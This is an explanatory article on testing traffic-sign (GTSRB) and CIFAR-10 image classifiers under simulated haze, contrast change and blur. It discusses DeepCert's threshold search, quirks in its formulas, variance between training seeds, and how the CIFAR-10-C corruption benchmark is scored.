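# Testing traffic-sign and CIFAR-10 classifiers under simulated haze, blur, weather and lighting

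## The two datasets and the idea of a contextual perturbation

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "frog". Driver-assistance systems use classifiers to read road signs in camera images, which can be degraded by haze, low sun, blur and water on the lens. To test a classifier under such conditions, researchers often take a public set of labelled photographs, alter them by computer to imitate the conditions, and count how many the classifier still labels correctly. Each alteration is a contextual perturbation, meaning a change to an image that imitates something expected where the system operates.

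Much of this work uses two datasets: the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Paterson, Wu and colleagues used both in *DeepCert* (2021) to measure the effect of haze, blur and contrast changes. Nan, Li and colleagues used them in *NAPPure* (2025) to test a way of cleaning up blurred, partly covered and distorted images before classification. How well such results apply to real roads depends partly on what the datasets contain and partly on what a researcher means by "robust", which has several meanings.

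### Classifiers and clean accuracy

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually scale these to between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness). The classifiers in these tests are neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the results on. Training adjusts the weights until the network usually gives the correct label its highest score. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images, kept out of training, that the network labels correctly.

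In a fully connected network, every unit in a layer receives every number from the previous layer. One first-layer unit therefore needs 3,072 weights for a 32×32 colour image, and the design does not reflect which pixels are next to each other. Between layers, these networks commonly apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across an image and reuses the same weights at every position. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes one that the Swiss team IDSIA built for traffic signs. This network takes a 48×48 colour image and passes 7×7 kernels over it, producing 100 maps of 42×42 numbers. A pooling step keeps only the largest number in each 2×2 block, which shrinks the maps to 21×21 and makes the network less sensitive to small shifts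 of the sign. Two more rounds of convolution and pooling leave 250 maps of 3×3, and two fully connected layers turn these into 43 scores, one for each type of sign.

Network design strongly affects accuracy even on unaltered images. Paterson and colleagues trained four ReLU-only networks and two CNNs on the seven speed-limit classes of GTSRB. The ReLU-only networks reached a clean accuracy of 82 to 87 percent, and the CNNs reached 98 to 99 percent. On CIFAR-10, the ReLU-only networks reached 47 to 53 percent and the CNNs 84 to 85 percent, where random guessing would score 10 percent. Researchers still use weak networks partly because formal verification, which proves mathematically that a label stays correct for every input in a defined set, scales poorly to large ones. *DeepCert* reports proofs only for its smallest networks, which mislabel about half of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

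### The German traffic signs

Stallkamp and colleagues built GTSRB from about ten hours of video that a car-mounted camera recorded on German roads in daytime in March, October and November 2010. As the car approached a sign, the camera captured it in about 5 to 250 frames, depending on speed. The team dropped every sign with fewer than 30 frames, then every class with fewer than nine signs, and took 30 evenly spaced frames of each remaining sign. This cut the dataset from 144,769 labelled images in 70 classes to 51,840 images in 43 classes, showing just over 1,700 physical signs.

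*Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual split as 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images, which together are one short of the 2012 total. All 30 frames of an individual sign are in the same set, so a network is never trained on a sign it is tested on. At 30 frames per sign, the test set contains about 420 separate signs. The classes are uneven in size, and roughly a third of the images show speed limits.

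Each image shows a single sign, cropped from a video frame with a margin of about 10 percent, so a classifier tested on GTSRB never has to find a sign in a street scene. The signs range from 15×15 to 222×193 pixels. Researchers rescale the crops to the size their network accepts, often 32×32, which loses detail in the large ones and stretches the small ones.

"Clean" here means unaltered, and many of the clean images are poor. Distant signs are coarse, near ones often show motion blur, and some frames have reflections or very low contrast. The annotations don't let researchers pick out the hazy or dark frames and compare accuracy on them directly. Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) point out in *CURE-TSR* that GTSRB doesn't record which difficult condition affects an image or how strongly, and that the way the images were gathered rules out controlled experiments. Simulation avoids these problems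 because a researcher who adds the haze knows exactly how much there is.

### The 2011 competition

GTSRB began as a contest at the 2011 International Joint Conference on Neural Networks. More than 20 teams entered the first stage, which was held online. In *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2011) acknowledge that this stage had flaws. Submissions were unlimited at first, and a few entrants filled the leaderboard with what looked like minor variations of one method. Tuning to the test set inflates scores, so the organisers imposed a limit of ten entries partway through. They used new images for the final.

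IDSIA won the final with a committee of CNNs that labelled 99.46 percent of the test images correctly. A CNN from New York University scored 98.31 percent, a random forest (a vote among 500 decision trees) 96.14 percent, and a simple linear method 95.68 percent.

The organisers tested 32 volunteers, who each labelled about 400 images and averaged 98.84 percent accuracy. They also tested eight candidates on 500 images and asked the best one to label all 12,630 images in the test set. That person was 99.22 percent accurate, making about 98 mistakes compared with about 68 for the committee. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.014), though the test counted frames of the same sign as separate cases.

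This result is one source of the claim that computers read traffic signs better than people. It applies to small cropped stills. The volunteers saw each one in the original, enlarged and with enhanced contrast, but without the road around it. Over 70 percent of the best human's errors were on speed limits, mostly where the digits were too coarse to read. More than 15 percent of the committee's errors came from a single diamond-shaped right-of-way sign, in frames so overexposed that its yellow centre had nearly vanished. People have little trouble with that sign because no other has its shape. The winning system therefore already had a weakness to lighting, though it barely lowered the system's clean accuracy of 99.46 percent.

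### CIFAR-10, and why researchers pair the two

Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. The images come from a larger collection assembled through image searches, from which paid students removed those that did not match the search word. The classes do not overlap, and pickup trucks are excluded from both the automobile and truck classes. Nobody plans to deploy a classifier for these ten classes at this resolution, so there is no expected weather or lighting against which to judge a result.

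The pair is attractive largely for practical reasons. Both datasets are public and small; the CIFAR-10 download is 163 megabytes. Once GTSRB images are rescaled to 32×32, they are the same size as CIFAR-10 images, so the same network designs and test code work for both. Keeping computation low matters even more in formal verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the annual contest's rules cap each benchmark at six hours of computing, which allows, for instance, 100 problems at 3.6 minutes each.

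The datasets also serve different purposes. Traffic-sign recognition is a use in which mistakes could hurt someone. Paterson and colleagues say they added CIFAR-10 to show that their method applies to a range of problems. It is a fairly weak check of this, because although agreement between the two datasets shows that a testing method isn't specific to road signs, both contain tiny pictures with one main object each, unlike the full frames from a vehicle's camera.

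### Why haze is a large change and an adversarial attack a small one

Much of the research on robustness concerns adversarial examples, images altered by a small pattern that someone has computed to make a particular network fail. To say what "small" means, researchers use an Lp norm, a measure of the distance between two images computed from their pixel differences. Write δ₁, δ₂ and so on for the changes in the 3,072 numbers. The Lp norm is then

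(|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δ₃₀₇₂|^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this adds up the sizes of all the changes, and with p = 2, it is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest change dominates, and the L∞ norm is the largest single difference. Some tests also use an "L0 norm", which counts how many pixels have changed.

A common L∞ limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03. Under this limit, each pixel value can change by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

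Haze exceeds that limit even at very low density. White haze at half density, which averages every pixel with white, moves a black pixel from 0 to 0.5. A mid-grey pixel changes by 0.25 and a white one doesn't change, but a single black pixel is enough to make the L∞ distance 0.5, about sixteen times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. In the L2 norm, half-density haze changes an all-black 32×32 image by about 27.7, while altering every value by 8/255 changes it by about 1.7. To keep a black pixel within 8/255, the haze could be only about 3 percent dense, too thin for most people to notice. Blur has a similar effect wherever a dark area meets a light one, because pixels along the edge move towards the average of the two sides.

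Raising the L∞ limit enough to include haze would also include images of other classes, as Nan and colleagues note. At a limit of 0.5, every image in the dataset could become the same blank grey square, because every value between 0 and 1 lies within 0.5 of mid-grey. No classifier could label that square correctly for all of them. Half-density haze halves the differences between pixels but keeps the pattern, so black digits on a white sign become grey digits on a white sign. Haze of a given colour moves an image far along a single line, whereas an L∞ limit allows a small change to each of the 3,072 pixel values independently.

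For six traffic-sign images and two small networks, *DeepCert* lists the smallest L∞ change that causes an error, which is between 0.002 and 0.010. The haze needed to cause an error on the same images ranges from 0.225 to 0.830, on a scale where 0 is the unaltered image and 1 is solid haze. We can therefore learn almost nothing about fog from a proof that covers every L∞ change up to 0.002. Small Lp limits make sense for some other networks. Paterson and colleagues mention a collision-avoidance system for aircraft whose inputs are quantities such as speed and course, where a small numerical change is a small physical one.

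The letter ε has two meanings in this research. In adversarial testing and much of formal verification, it is the limit on pixel change, and the verification contest typically uses it this way. In tests of contextual perturbations, it is the perturbation level, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much haze or blur to apply. An ε of 0.1 can therefore mean either a severe attack or a light haze, depending on which definition a paper uses.

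### Three questions behind the word "robust"

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separate two meanings that people often run together. Corruption robustness, in their terms, is an average. Pick a corruption c at random, ideally as often as it occurs in the world, apply it to a random test image x with true label y, and ask how likely the classifier f is to be right:

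E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ].

Adversarial robustness replaces average accuracy with worst-case accuracy, the accuracy that remains under the most damaging change within a small limit. The same measure can be applied to non-adversarial changes, such as all haze levels from 0 to 0.5 or all rotations up to 15 degrees. Berghoff and colleagues score traffic-sign networks this way, counting an image as robust only if the network labels it correctly under every transformation in the range. They look for failures by trying transformations and can miss some, so the true score may be lower than the one they report.

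Average and worst-case results can differ sharply. A classifier that reads a sign correctly at nine haze levels out of ten averages 90 percent on that sign but fails in the worst case. The choice of perturbation matters at least as much, so a robustness score can mislead if the perturbation isn't named. Berghoff and colleagues tested two networks with clean accuracies of 99.0 and 97.4 percent, and both kept the right label for at least 93.9 percent of images under Gaussian noise, rotation and simple brightness changes. Under L∞ pixel changes, the less accurate network kept the right label for only about half the images, and the more accurate one for virtually none.

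Engineers and regulators want to know how reliable the system will be in its operational design domain, the stated conditions, such as roads, weather and light, in which it is meant to work. Estimating this requires knowing how often each condition occurs. For example, a hypothetical classifier might be right 99 percent of the time in clear air and 60 percent of the time in dense haze. If 1 percent of the signs it encounters are in dense haze and the rest are in clear air, its overall accuracy is 98.6 percent. On a route where 20 percent of the signs are in dense haze, its accuracy falls to 91.2 percent, even though the classifier and its benchmark scores are the same.

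Neither dataset supplies those frequencies. CIFAR-10 has no operational design domain. GTSRB implies one, German roads by day, but its makers chose frames for variety among signs and did not try to match how often drivers meet each kind of weather. Berghoff and colleagues add that roads are an unusually hard case because light and season change, signs fade or collect stickers, and the camera ages and gets dirty. At a border-control gate, by contrast, the operator can keep the lighting and camera position fixed, so conditions in use can stay close to those in training.

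## Tests that raise one perturbation until the classifier fails

A test at one haze level measures a classifier's accuracy at that level only. In *DeepCert*, Paterson and colleagues instead vary the level for each image to find where the classifier starts to get it wrong, which they use as the image's failure threshold. With thresholds for thousands of images, they can plot accuracy against haze level and see where one network becomes more accurate than another.

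Raising a perturbation until the classifier fails matters because a few preset strengths can all fall in the range where accuracy barely changes. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) compares two fog tests on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Across the five fog strengths in ImageNet-C, a published set of corrupted photographs, accuracy varied by 2.2 percentage points. When the fog was thickened until the models failed, accuracy varied by 55.4 points. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, also found that testing across a continuous range of corruption levels exposes weaknesses that existing benchmarks miss.

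### The haze, contrast and blur formulas

Each perturbation is a formula that turns a pixel value x into a new value x′ at a given level ε. For haze, the formula mixes the pixel with a haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC.

The team's released software, Contextual Robustness, uses white haze, so C is 1 for red, green and blue. At ε = 0.5, a dark digit with a value of 0.1 rises to 0.55, and its pale background rises from 0.9 to 0.95. At ε = 0.9 they are 0.91 and 0.99, and at ε = 1 both are 1, so the digit is no longer visible. A red pixel from the sign's rim, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), turns pink at ε = 0.5, with values of (0.9, 0.55, 0.55). The formula applies haze uniformly across the image, and ε is only a proxy for haze density, with no fixed relation to visibility in metres.

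The contrast formula is

x′ = (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε), with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1.

Paterson and colleagues introduce it as a model of what happens when a fixed-aperture lens or an extreme range of brightness compresses the contrast in an image. The formula does the opposite. Rewriting the top line as (0.5 − 0.5ε) + (x − 0.5) gives

x′ = 0.5 + (x − 0.5)/(1 − ε)

before clipping. Each value moves away from mid-grey, and its distance from 0.5 grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.5 that distance doubles, so 0.4 becomes 0.3 and 0.6 becomes 0.7. A value of 0.2 would become −0.1, which the formula clips to 0, and 0.9 would become 1.3, which it clips to 1. Everything darker than 0.25 ends up black and everything lighter than 0.75 ends up white. The paper does go on to say that bright parts get lighter and dark parts darker, and the function in the released code, *Source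 code for contextual_robustness.transforms*, has the name "increase_contrast".

*DeepCert*'s contrast formula increases contrast. At the same ε, it exactly reverses x′ = 0.5 + (1 − ε)(x − 0.5), which reduces contrast by moving pixels towards mid-grey and is the haze formula with grey haze (C = 0.5). The contrast results therefore apply to harsh light, in which highlights and shadows lose their detail, and do not show how a network copes with a sign that looks flat and washed out. The white-haze results come closer to showing that, because haze shrinks the differences between pixels.

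Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

x′(i, j) = Σ α(k, l) · x(i + k, j + l).

Here i and j give the pixel's position, and k and l run over a square centred on it, 17 pixels wide in the released code. The weights α follow a Gaussian curve and add up to 1. The curve's standard deviation, σ, sets how far the blur spreads. Suppose a black vertical line (value 0) one pixel wide crosses a white area (value 1), and σ is 1.4 pixels. For a pixel on the line, the weights in the line's column add up to about 0.28, and the other 0.72 fall on white. The line therefore fades from 0 to 0.72, while the white pixels on either side of it darken to 0.78. This is a lot of blur for a 32×32 image, where the strokes of a digit may be only a pixel or two wide.

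The paper describes ε as proportional to σ, but in Contextual Robustness the relation works out as σ = 8.5/(20 − 19.99ε) pixels. This gives 0.43 at ε = 0, 0.85 at 0.5, 1.4 at 0.7, 4.2 at 0.9 and 850 at 1, where the blur amounts to a plain average over the whole square. The first half of the scale adds less than half a pixel to σ, and most of the change comes near the top. Surviving blur up to 0.7 and surviving haze up to 0.7 are therefore not equally hard tests. The blur function also alters the image slightly at level 0, where it would raise the black line to 0.24.

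### Nine guesses per image

The software first sets aside every image that the network gets wrong without any perturbation. For each remaining image, it runs the binary search shown in *Source code for contextual_robustness.test*. The search starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and tests the midpoint. If the network labels the image correctly there, the search keeps the upper half; otherwise it keeps the lower half. It repeats this until the interval is no wider than 0.002. Eight halvings leave a width of about 0.0039 and a ninth leaves about 0.00195, so every search takes nine tests.

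For one traffic-sign image and one small network, Paterson and colleagues give a haze threshold of 0.225. That is 115/512, rounded, and only one series of guesses leads to it:

| Guess | Haze level | Network's label | Interval left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | wrong | 0 to 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.250 | wrong | 0 to 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.125 | right | 0.125 to 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.188 | right | 0.188 to 0.250 |
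| 5 | 0.219 | right | 0.219 to 0.250 |
| 6 | 0.234 | wrong | 0.219 to 0.234 |
| 7 | 0.227 | wrong | 0.219 to 0.227 |
| 8 | 0.223 | right | 0.223 to 0.227 |
| 9 | 0.225 | wrong | 0.223 to 0.225 |

Trying every level in steps of 0.002 would take 500 predictions per image, or about two million for a test set of 4,110 images, while the binary search takes about 37,000 for the whole set.

The saving depends on the assumption that once a network misclassifies an image, it also misclassifies it at every higher level. In the example, the search tried nothing between 0 and 0.125, so it would have missed a brief failure at 0.05. Paterson and colleagues found a CIFAR-10 image that a network misclassifies, then classifies correctly, then misclassifies again as haze thickens. They warn in their documentation that the quick test may not find the real threshold for every image.

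Evidence from a related setting suggests that the assumption is usually reasonable but not safe for every perturbation. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) applied 42 camera perturbations to a driving model and found that error clearly rose with each step in severity for 32 of them. These results are averages, but the search works on individual images, which can switch between passing and failing as severity increases even when average error rises smoothly.

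### What the accuracy curves plot

*Source code for contextual_robustness.reporting* calculates the accuracy-against-ε curve from a threshold recorded for each image, rather than by perturbing the whole test set at each level and counting correct labels. The height of the curve at 0.6, for example, is the share of all test images with a recorded threshold of 0.6 or more. Images that the network got wrong at the start count as failures at every level. An image gets a threshold of 1 if all nine guesses come out right.

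A curve built this way never rises as the perturbation increases. If the search assumption holds for every image, the curve's value at 0.6 is both the ordinary accuracy at 0.6 and the worst-case accuracy over all levels up to 0.6. If the assumption does not hold for some images, the value is neither, because an image that failed at 0.3 and recovered by 0.6 still counts as wrong at 0.6, and an image whose failure the search missed counts as right.

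An engineer who knows how often each haze level occurs on a route can weight the curve by those frequencies, and can reuse the same curve for other routes without new tests.

### Six networks on speed-limit signs

For the traffic-sign study, Paterson and colleagues took the GTSRB images of seven speed limits: 30, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 and 120 km/h. This gave them 11,220 training images and 4,110 test images. Since GTSRB has 30 frames of each sign, the test images show only 137 physical signs. The team trained two networks at each of three levels of complexity, and later did the same for CIFAR-10. The clean accuracies, in percent, were:

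| Type of network | GTSRB speed limits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small, ReLU-only | 81.6 (1A), 84.7 (1B) | 49.1 (4A), 47.5 (4B) |
| Large, ReLU-only | 86.8 (2A), 86.6 (2B) | 53.2 (5A), 53.0 (5B) |
| Convolutional (CNN) | 98.8 (3A), 98.4 (3B) | 84.1 (6A), 85.2 (6B) |

Model 3A is more accurate than model 3B on unaltered traffic signs (0.988 versus 0.984) and through most of the haze range, but 3B is more accurate above a haze level of about 0.7. Among the four ReLU-only networks, model 2A is the most accurate on unaltered signs, but its accuracy falls so fast that others are more accurate than it with only a little haze.

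The models' ranking changes again with the type of perturbation. Under the contrast formula, 3B does better than 3A. Model 2B, which holds up fairly well in haze, does badly when contrast increases. Someone choosing a network by clean accuracy alone would pick 3A without knowing that it is the weaker of the two CNNs in harsh light.

Curves for single classes show differences that are not visible in the overall curve. 3B tolerates more haze than 3A on 30 km/h signs but less on 70 km/h signs. It also fails on a number of 70 km/h images at very low haze levels where 3A does not. Paterson and colleagues suggest that an engineer who wants to use 3B should look for a common feature in those images, then retrain the network with more data or work around the weakness when the system is running. The software can also produce a counterexample for each class, hazed to about the average level at which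 the network fails. A road-safety specialist can use that image to judge whether drivers meet such conditions, without needing to understand ε.

### Why the 50 km/h sign looks immune to haze

Both CNNs stay accurate on the 50 km/h signs as haze increases, while their accuracy on every other class declines. At ε = 1 every image is the same solid white square, and both CNNs label it 50 km/h, so they get every 50 km/h sign right and every other sign wrong. Their high accuracy on this class does not mean they are especially good at recognizing the sign through haze. A classifier that always answered 50 km/h would score 18 percent on this test set, because 750 of the 4,110 images belong to that class.

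The blank image also makes the search least reliable for 50 km/h signs, the class that looks safest. A binary search for a threshold needs the network to be right at the bottom of the interval and wrong at the top, but for these signs it is right at the top. If haze makes the network misclassify one of them at 0.6, its label must become correct again somewhere between 0.6 and 1. If the search happens to test only levels where the label is correct, it records a threshold of 1 and the curve omits the failure.

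*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) offers a possible reason for the choice of 50 km/h. Across eight datasets, including a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, it found that as inputs get further from the training data, a network's output tends to move towards the best answer it could give without using the input. For a classifier, that answer is a set of scores matching each class's share of the training data. This fits the *DeepCert* study, where the 50 km/h class has the most training images. But it has 2,010 and the 30 km/h class has 1,980, a difference of only 30 images, the number of frames of a single sign, so the fit may be a coincidence.

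Whatever the cause of its high score on 50 km/h signs in dense haze, the network may also misread 30 km/h signs as 50 km/h, which the class curve doesn't show. A count of how often other signs are misclassified as 50 km/h would reveal this. The paper doesn't report one, although the software saves the wrong label along with each threshold.

Another remedy is to stop the test before the image is empty. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a framework for testing driver-assistance systems, sets its maximum for most perturbations just below the point where three human assessors can no longer tell from the image what a driver should do. A similar limit would exclude the blank square, for which no label is meaningfully correct, and the levels just below it.

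### CIFAR-10 and the blur reversal

The CIFAR-10 networks show the same general pattern as the traffic-sign networks. Accuracy falls as each perturbation gets stronger, and the best network in light haze is not the best in heavy haze. The CNNs start more than 30 points ahead of the ReLU-only networks and keep a clear lead under most conditions.

Blur is the exception, because both CNNs become less accurate than the simpler networks above a level of 0.7 (σ above 1.4 pixels by the released formula). The simpler networks classify only about half of the unaltered images correctly. Paterson and colleagues don't explain this reversal. One possibility, which they did not test, is that the fully connected networks rely more on broad areas of colour, which survive blur better than the small local patterns, such as edges, that convolutional kernels detect.

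The accuracy ranking of two models can also reverse within individual classes. Model 6A is less accurate than 6B on blurred cats until the blur level passes 0.7, and more accurate above that.

### How much weight the rankings can bear

On clean images, 3A is 0.4 percentage points more accurate than 3B, a difference of about 16 images in 4,110, or roughly half the frames of one physical sign. Frames of the same sign look alike, and a network tends to get many of them right or wrong together, so one difficult sign could account for the whole gap. The two networks may therefore be equally accurate on clean images, in which case it would be wrong to say that their ranking "reverses" in haze.

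The ranking may also partly reflect chance, because the team trained each network only once. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the images in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found pairs of CIFAR-10 networks with identical set-ups and different seeds whose test accuracy differed by more than 1 percentage point. Most of that difference was chance in which test images each network got right, and it would not carry over to new images. The 1.1-point gap between 6A and 6B is about this size, and the paper does not explain how the A and B networks differ.

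The random seed used in training can affect accuracy more on perturbed images than on clean ones. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes 50 copies of one standard network, trained on the large ImageNet photograph collection and differing only in the seed. Their average accuracy on clean images was 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Under the strongest contrast change, the average was 9.1 percent and the standard deviation was 0.8 points. The copies that did best on clean images did not reliably do best on corrupted images.

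Later papers also report that robustness varies between training runs of the same method. In *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), eight runs had clean accuracies between 68.2 and 68.5 percent, but their accuracies on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2 to 37.6 percent. The ImageNet-C range is about eleven times as wide as the clean one, though the paper calls this variance minimal. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tests robustness by proving that a label survives small pixel changes, and reports a gap of 83 percentage points between the best and worst of ten seeds.

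*DeepCert* tests two networks per design, so it can't establish that one way of building or training a network handles haze better than another when the difference is as small as that between 3A and 3B. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) likewise argues that in medical imaging, variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to call one model better. The blur result on CIFAR-10 is more reliable, since both CNNs fall below the simpler networks. Even so, a few more training runs of each design would have removed much of the doubt and taken little compute at this image size.

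An engineer choosing between two finished networks doesn't need to know whether 3B does well in dense haze because of its design or a lucky seed, as long as it also does well on new images. The 50-copy experiment gives some reason to think that such differences can be real properties of a particular network. The engineer would need to test both networks on a new set of signs, preferably many more than 137.

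The method also tests only one perturbation at a time. On a wet, foggy evening, a camera may face haze, blur from droplets and poor light together, and a network that withstands each alone may fail on the combination. Binary search does not extend easily to combinations, because how much blur the network can tolerate on an image depends on how much haze there is. With two perturbations, each image therefore has a boundary line instead of a single failure threshold. Paterson and colleagues list more complex models of natural phenomena as future work, along with changes that affect only part of an image, such as raindrops on a lens.

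### Switching networks as haze thickens

Because the best network depends on the haze level, Paterson and colleagues propose that a system could include more than one network. With an extra sensor to measure haze, it might use 3A in clear air and light haze and switch to 3B above a haze level of about 0.7. They suggest that switching may also improve robustness to haze on CIFAR-10.

They did not build or test such a system, so its benefit is unknown. It could outperform 3A alone only at haze levels above 0.7, and by at most the gap between the two curves at each level. At 0.7, white haze has already removed 70 percent of the difference between a digit and its background. If a vehicle is seldom in haze that dense, switching would hardly change its overall accuracy.

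The system would also have to measure haze on the same scale as ε, and existing methods for judging image quality from the camera alone do not yet do this well. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a dataset of driving images with 12 kinds of corruption, includes a baseline model that estimates how degraded each image is. The correlation between its estimates and the true severity was 0.77 for underexposure, between 0.47 and 0.64 for a group of conditions that includes fog, and only 0.12 for defocus blur. With errors of that size, a system would often run the wrong network near the crossover. This would reduce accuracy only slightly, because the two networks are about equally accurate there, but errors far from the crossover would matter more.

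A haze reading alone isn't enough either, because 3B also leads under increased contrast. The system would need to identify the kind of degradation, and *DeepCert* has no curves for setting a rule when haze and glare are mixed. It would also need new curves after each retraining, since a new seed could move or remove the crossover.

More simply, developers could add hazy images to the training data and use one network throughout, or they could let the network decline to answer. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each choice, which was 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. On unfamiliar images these networks tended to abstain, because that is the best choice when a network can't classify its input reliably. The six traffic-sign networks in the *DeepCert* study couldn't abstain, so they had to output a speed limit even for a white square.

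## Fixed test suites of corrupted images

*DeepCert*'s thresholds depend on its own formulas for haze, contrast and blur, so a team that simulates haze differently can't compare its thresholds with *DeepCert*'s. A corruption suite avoids this problem by giving every team the same altered images. It is a published test set made by applying a fixed list of corruptions to existing images at a few fixed strengths, called severities. The lists usually include camera noise and file compression as well as weather and lighting.

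The standard suite for CIFAR-10 is CIFAR-10-C. The nearest equivalent for traffic signs is CURE-TSR, which uses Belgian signs instead of the German ones in GTSRB.

### How CIFAR-10-C was made

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed their corruptions mainly for ImageNet photographs and published the altered images as ImageNet-C. They released CIFAR-10-C with it as one of several smaller editions. Both contain the same 15 corruptions:

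| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption has five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of every image. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the full suite contains 750,000.

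Some corruptions also vary at random within a severity level. The fog algorithm, for example, draws a different irregular cloud on each image. *DeepCert*'s haze is uniform, so a sign always looks the same at a given haze level.

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to know how networks perform on corruptions they were not trained on, since people can cope with a photo filter they have never seen. They therefore ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do. Researchers may still train on other distortions and use routine steps such as cropping and mirroring. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply four extra corruptions for tuning a method before the final test, one for each group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and a change in colour saturation.

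### Turning 75 error rates into one score

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so a plain average of error rates depends heavily on the hardest corruptions. For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a CNN from 2012. Write E(s, c) for the tested network's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(s, c) for AlexNet's. The corruption error is

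CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)].

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet scores 100 percent by definition, and lower is better.

A network can get a good mCE just by being accurate on clean images. The relative corruption error therefore counts only the errors that the corruption adds. It subtracts each network's clean error from every term:

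Relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σ [A(s, c) − A(clean)],

where both sums run over the five severities. Here is an example with invented error rates for fog, in percent:

| Network | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44 | 60 | 68 | 76 | 82 | 89 | 375 |
| Newer network | 24 | 40 | 48 | 56 | 62 | 69 | 275 |

The newer network's corruption error is 275/375, or 73 percent. The relative version subtracts 5 × 24 = 120 from 275 and 5 × 44 = 220 from 375. Both results are 155, so the relative corruption error is 100 percent. Fog raises the error of the newer network and AlexNet by the same amount, so the newer network makes fewer mistakes in fog only because it makes fewer mistakes everywhere.

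Hendrycks and Dietterich found much the same with real networks. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, has a clean error of 23.9 percent, against AlexNet's 43.5, and an mCE of 76.7 percent. Its relative mCE is 105 percent, so corruption reduces its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's. Some other designs improved on both measures. ResNeXt-50, whose clean error is only one point lower than ResNet-50's, has an mCE of 68.2 percent and a relative mCE of 88.6 percent.

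Papers that use CIFAR-10-C usually don't divide by AlexNet's error rate. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) averages the plain error rates over all 15 corruptions and five severities, and later papers often report average accuracy instead. An error of 20 percent on CIFAR-10-C therefore means the network mislabels a fifth of the corrupted images, while an mCE of 20 percent on ImageNet-C means it makes about a fifth as many mistakes as AlexNet.

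### CIFAR-10-C scores since 2019

Hendrycks and colleagues tested four CNN designs on CIFAR-10-C. The networks mislabelled 26.9 to 30.8 percent of the images after standard training, and 10.9 to 15.0 percent after training with the group's own method, AugMix. AugMix is a form of data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the training images. It puts each image through three random chains of simple operations, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colour levels, then blends the three results with one another and with the original. Training also penalises the network for giving different scores to the original and to two of these blends.

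RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks later results. The table shows some of its entries and one newer result, all as percentages of images labelled correctly:

| Training method | Year | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-10-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | 94.78 | 73.46 |
| AugMix | 2019 | 95.83 | 89.09 |
| Group of pruned networks | 2021 | 96.56 | 92.78 |
| NoisyMix | 2022 | 96.73 | 92.78 |
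| Siedel and colleagues | 2025 | 97.01 | 93.54 |

The two entries at 92.78 percent share first place on the leaderboard, whose newest CIFAR-10-C entries date from 2022. One combines several networks, each with 95 percent of its weights removed. The other, NoisyMix, adds noise injection to AugMix-style blending.

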